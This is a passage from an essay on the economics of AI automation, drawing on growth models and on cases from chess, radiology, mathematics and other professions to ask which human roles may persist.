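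Growiec uses photography as an example of the switch. Kodak employed nearly 145,300 people at its peak and benefited from partial automation for decades. Instagram started in 2010 with a team of fifteen and sold for over a billion dollars two years later. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because Instagram never made cameras or film, and its users took pictures with phones made by companies with large workforces.

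In the model, full automation also reduces employment, because people stop working when the wage becomes very small compared with their income from machines. This assumes that they receive some of that income. Someone who owned no machines would have to keep working or depend on other people's support.

Growiec also leaves out new tasks. If people keep inventing tasks that machines can't do at first, there will still be work for people after machines have taken over all the old ones. On the other hand, the model assumes that every worker can do the last step. If that step needs a rare skill, people without it can lose their jobs under partial automation too.

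### How fast the remaining human steps could disappear

Even if AI can eventually do everything, a few human steps could slow growth for decades. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, call such steps "weak links". They first ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ)).

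Here s is those tasks' share of the economy's costs, and σ measures how easily tasks can substitute for one another. When σ is 0, the economy needs tasks in fixed proportions. When it is 1 or above, no single task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3.

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1%. Doing all cognitive work infinitely well would raise output by only 18%, with cognitive work estimated at a third of the economy. These results are sensitive to σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. For cognitive work, the gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

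The 18% figure is based on holding the output of all other tasks fixed, so the people who used to do cognitive work do nothing else. In the ten-hour example, output rises because the freed time goes to the remaining work. If everyone who used to do cognitive work moved to the remaining human tasks and was as good at them as the people already there, the same production function would give a gain of about 48%. Some may be less good at their new work, such as an accountant who becomes an electrician, so the gain would probably be between 18% and 48%.

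Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which people can change tasks and automation speeds up research that leads to more automation. If AI continues the pattern of US private business since 1950, average income in 2060 is 13% higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040, and then accelerates without limit before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

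In the slower scenario, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether people keep 3% of tasks forever or eventually lose them all, but in the faster one it matters within a few decades. It is hard to tell from Jones and Tonetti's data which scenario is closer to reality. To measure past automation, they asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. They estimate that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

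In *Data-Driven Automation*, Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026) study whether the human tasks disappear at all. In their model, AI gets better at a task as data about it accumulate. Doing the task adds to the data, whether a person or a machine does it, so people help to train their replacements by working. A machine's productivity is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power η, which is between 0 and 1. If η is 0.5, doubling the data makes the machine 41% more productive.

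The outcome depends on η and on σ, the measure of substitution used earlier. If σ is at most 1/η, the economy ends up fully automated. When η is 0.5, this means any σ up to 2. If σ is higher, automation can stop partway, because the economy concentrates on what machines already do well and the other tasks never produce enough data. But if data from each task also help with related tasks, and these links connect all tasks in the economy, directly or through other tasks, full automation follows whatever the values of σ and η.

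This reverses the role of complements in Growiec's model, where they protect wages as long as one step needs a person. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, strong complements lead to full automation. The economy can't do without the hard tasks, so people keep doing them and produce the data that machines need. Wages rise at first and then stagnate, whereas under partial automation they keep growing.

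Full automation could still take a very long time. If the stock of machines does not grow, the human share of tasks shrinks more and more slowly. For example, it might halve between years 10 and 20, again by year 40, and again by year 80. Investment in machines greatly speeds up growth.

Li and colleagues' case for lasting partial automation assumes that firms have to pay for data. If firms get data free as they work, that case weakens every year. But Farboodi and colleagues assume that enough data will make a machine productive at any task. No amount of data would give a machine the legal right to sign an audit, so their result does not cover steps that require a person for legal or similar reasons.

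### Chess: a partnership that stopped paying

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. A year later, Kasparov introduced a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer. In the "freestyle" tournaments of 2005 to 2008, people and programs could work together in any combination. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), the human-computer teams, known as centaurs, outperformed both the best people and the best machines. Centaur players said they could tell where they had an advantage over their program, even though the program was better at chess than any human.

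The partnership was therefore still useful 11 years after Deep Blue's victory. There is no exact date when it stopped being useful. By 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen, among others, found it hard to see much advantage in adding a person. In 2017 a program called Zor won the Ultimate Challenge, a freestyle tournament with $20,000 in prizes, and the best centaur came third. The same year, Kasparov still thought that a centaur with the right operator could beat the top programs.

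One tournament is weak evidence, and the records of this one are unreliable. A poster in the forum thread *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017* checked the official database and found that it did not list some players as centaurs in rounds where they had competed as centaurs. ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* maintains that correspondence players still contribute to opening research, but ChessBase sells the databases these players use. The centaurs' advantage probably disappeared between 2008 and 2017, at least in games with a time limit.

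*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) explains why the advantage would shrink. A player with a very strong chess program, like a reviewer of very accurate AI answers, has few mistakes to correct and many chances to make a good choice worse. The paper also summarises a 2023 study by Krakowski and colleagues, which found that once players had strong programs, ordinary chess ability predicted their results less well. Skill at choosing and tuning the programs began to matter instead, so people still had a role for a while.

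Combining two kinds of player may produce a real gain even when neither is human. Shoresh simulated teams made up of a program that imitates human play and a much stronger engine, and found high potential for synergy. If the imitating program can supply the complementary moves, a firm could get the benefit of partnership by pairing two machines.

People disagree about how well chess predicts what will happen in other fields. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, a player who won a North American tournament in 1996 describes the game as a "canary in the coal mine" for accountants, doctors and lawyers. In *Gwern about centaurs*, avturchin (2018) relays the writer Gwern's prediction that no useful combination of human and machine would last more than ten years. A commenter objected that chess, unlike most human activities, has limited options and no hidden information. Gwern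 replied that, if so, Cowen and Kasparov should not have drawn general lessons from chess either.

Gwern's reply is a fair response to people who cited centaurs as proof that partnership would last, but it does not answer the objection. A chess program has the whole board and an exact definition of winning, while a lawyer's AI may have no information about what the supplier is hiding or what the client would accept. People will probably remain useful for longer in that kind of work than they did in chess, but we can't tell from chess how much longer.

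### Radiology: a forecast that failed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He expected AI to do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, there are too few radiologists. According to Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026), some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month, even though US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI imaging products.

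The article quotes an explanation from *Messy Jobs*, a 2026 book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu: "AI can automate a task inside a job without automating the entire job." Radiologists also compare what they see with the patient's history, decide how urgent it is, explain it to others and sign the report.

Some jobs are easier to split up than this. pushandutt's *How to AI?* describes Garicano's distinction between weak bundles, whose tasks a firm can separate cheaply, and strong bundles, in which judgement, liability or context ties the tasks together. Travel agents had a weak bundle. After machines took over booking trips, employment at travel agencies fell to 60% below its peak. The remaining agents moved to more expensive services, and their pay rose from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average.

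Radiology resembles the partial phase of Growiec's model, in which human work is scarce and demand for it grows. But an ageing population has also increased the number of scans, so radiologists might have been in demand even without AI. If the number of scans had stayed constant, reductions in workload like those in the Swedish mammography trial could have reduced the need for radiologists.

Hinton was wrong about jobs but much closer to right about reading images, since the AI in the chest X-ray experiment was more accurate than most of the radiologists. The shortage of radiologists also gives hospitals a stronger reason to automate some readings completely, because patients who wait a month for a radiologist may be worse off than those who get an AI's answer at once.

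### Mathematics: from guide to onlooker

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The agents proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

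People may have contributed more than this account implies. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The same day, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that fluids can reach infinite speeds with no outside force. This result is stronger than OpenAI's, because a force of zero is one kind of smooth force.

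The two proofs don't establish that people with AI do better than AI alone. The stronger proof came ten weeks later, possibly with better AI, and nobody has reported what Claude would have done on either problem without a mathematician. Alpöge's description does suggest that a person who is useful at the start of a task can be unnecessary by the end.

Mathematicians also have an advantage that most professions lack, because a computer can check their proofs, whereas no program can certify a supply contract in the same way. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), with a computer doing nearly all of the checking.

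People still chose the problems. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives this as an example of a weak link, because computers can do the calculations quickly but people must decide which hypothesis to test. Many leading mathematicians dislike the AI companies' choices. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medal winners accept that AI can solve major problems, but argue that the real goal is understanding and that solving problems is only a proxy for it.

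### Which reasons for keeping a person could last?

Better AI directly weakens two of the main reasons for partial automation, which are that people correct the AI's errors and that they know things it doesn't. A company can supply much of the missing knowledge by giving the AI access to its email, meetings and records. Farboodi and colleagues point to growing efforts to collect data in workplaces. Knowledge that people pick up informally, such as a rumour the lawyer hears over lunch, will be harder to capture.

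#### Legal responsibility

Some reasons for automating only part of a task do not depend on how good the AI is. An accountant who signs an audit can be held legally liable if it is wrong, and pushandutt notes that banks and regulators rely on that signature. A more accurate AI does not change who is legally responsible.

Lawmakers could change it, however, by making the company that sells or uses the AI liable. An insurer could estimate the risk by testing the AI on thousands of old audits. Signing also takes little work, and if the accountant signs whatever the AI produces, the law has kept a person in the process without making the audit better. Legal rules can therefore keep partial automation in place after it stops producing better work than full automation.

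#### Customers' preferences

Customers may want a person even if an AI would do the work equally well. Chess fans, for example, still watch grandmasters even though phone programs play better. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for at least several decades, including running a kindergarten class, playing professional sport and helping a patient with dementia through a confused night.

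Evidence from business is harder to interpret. In 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an AI agent had replaced about 700 customer-service workers. Fifteen months later it was hiring people again because the service had got worse, according to pushandutt. Its customers may have missed talking to a person, or they may just have wanted their problems solved, which a better AI could do.

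Whether clients choose a person over AI also depends on the difference in price. A client who would pay 10% more for a human adviser may not pay ten times as much. Some travellers still pay for a human travel agent, but too few to have saved most of the jobs.

#### The choice of goals

Choosing goals is probably the hardest part to hand over to AI, because better accuracy alone does not determine which goals to pursue. A company has to decide whether it cares more about a low price or a reliable supplier before anyone can judge whether a contract is good. Ciancarini and Pareschi likewise think that people can remain valuable in setting objectives, choosing tools and handling exceptions after they have stopped being useful for individual decisions.

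AI could still take over much of this in practice. It might learn from a company's past decisions to predict what its managers would want, and busy managers might approve the predictions without much thought, even though they would still have the right to choose.

Choosing a goal also takes much less time than achieving it. If someone spends six minutes setting the goal for a task that used to take ten hours, and AI does everything else, the same staff can direct a hundred times as many tasks. Partial automation could then last indefinitely, but the staff would all have enough work only if demand grew a hundredfold.
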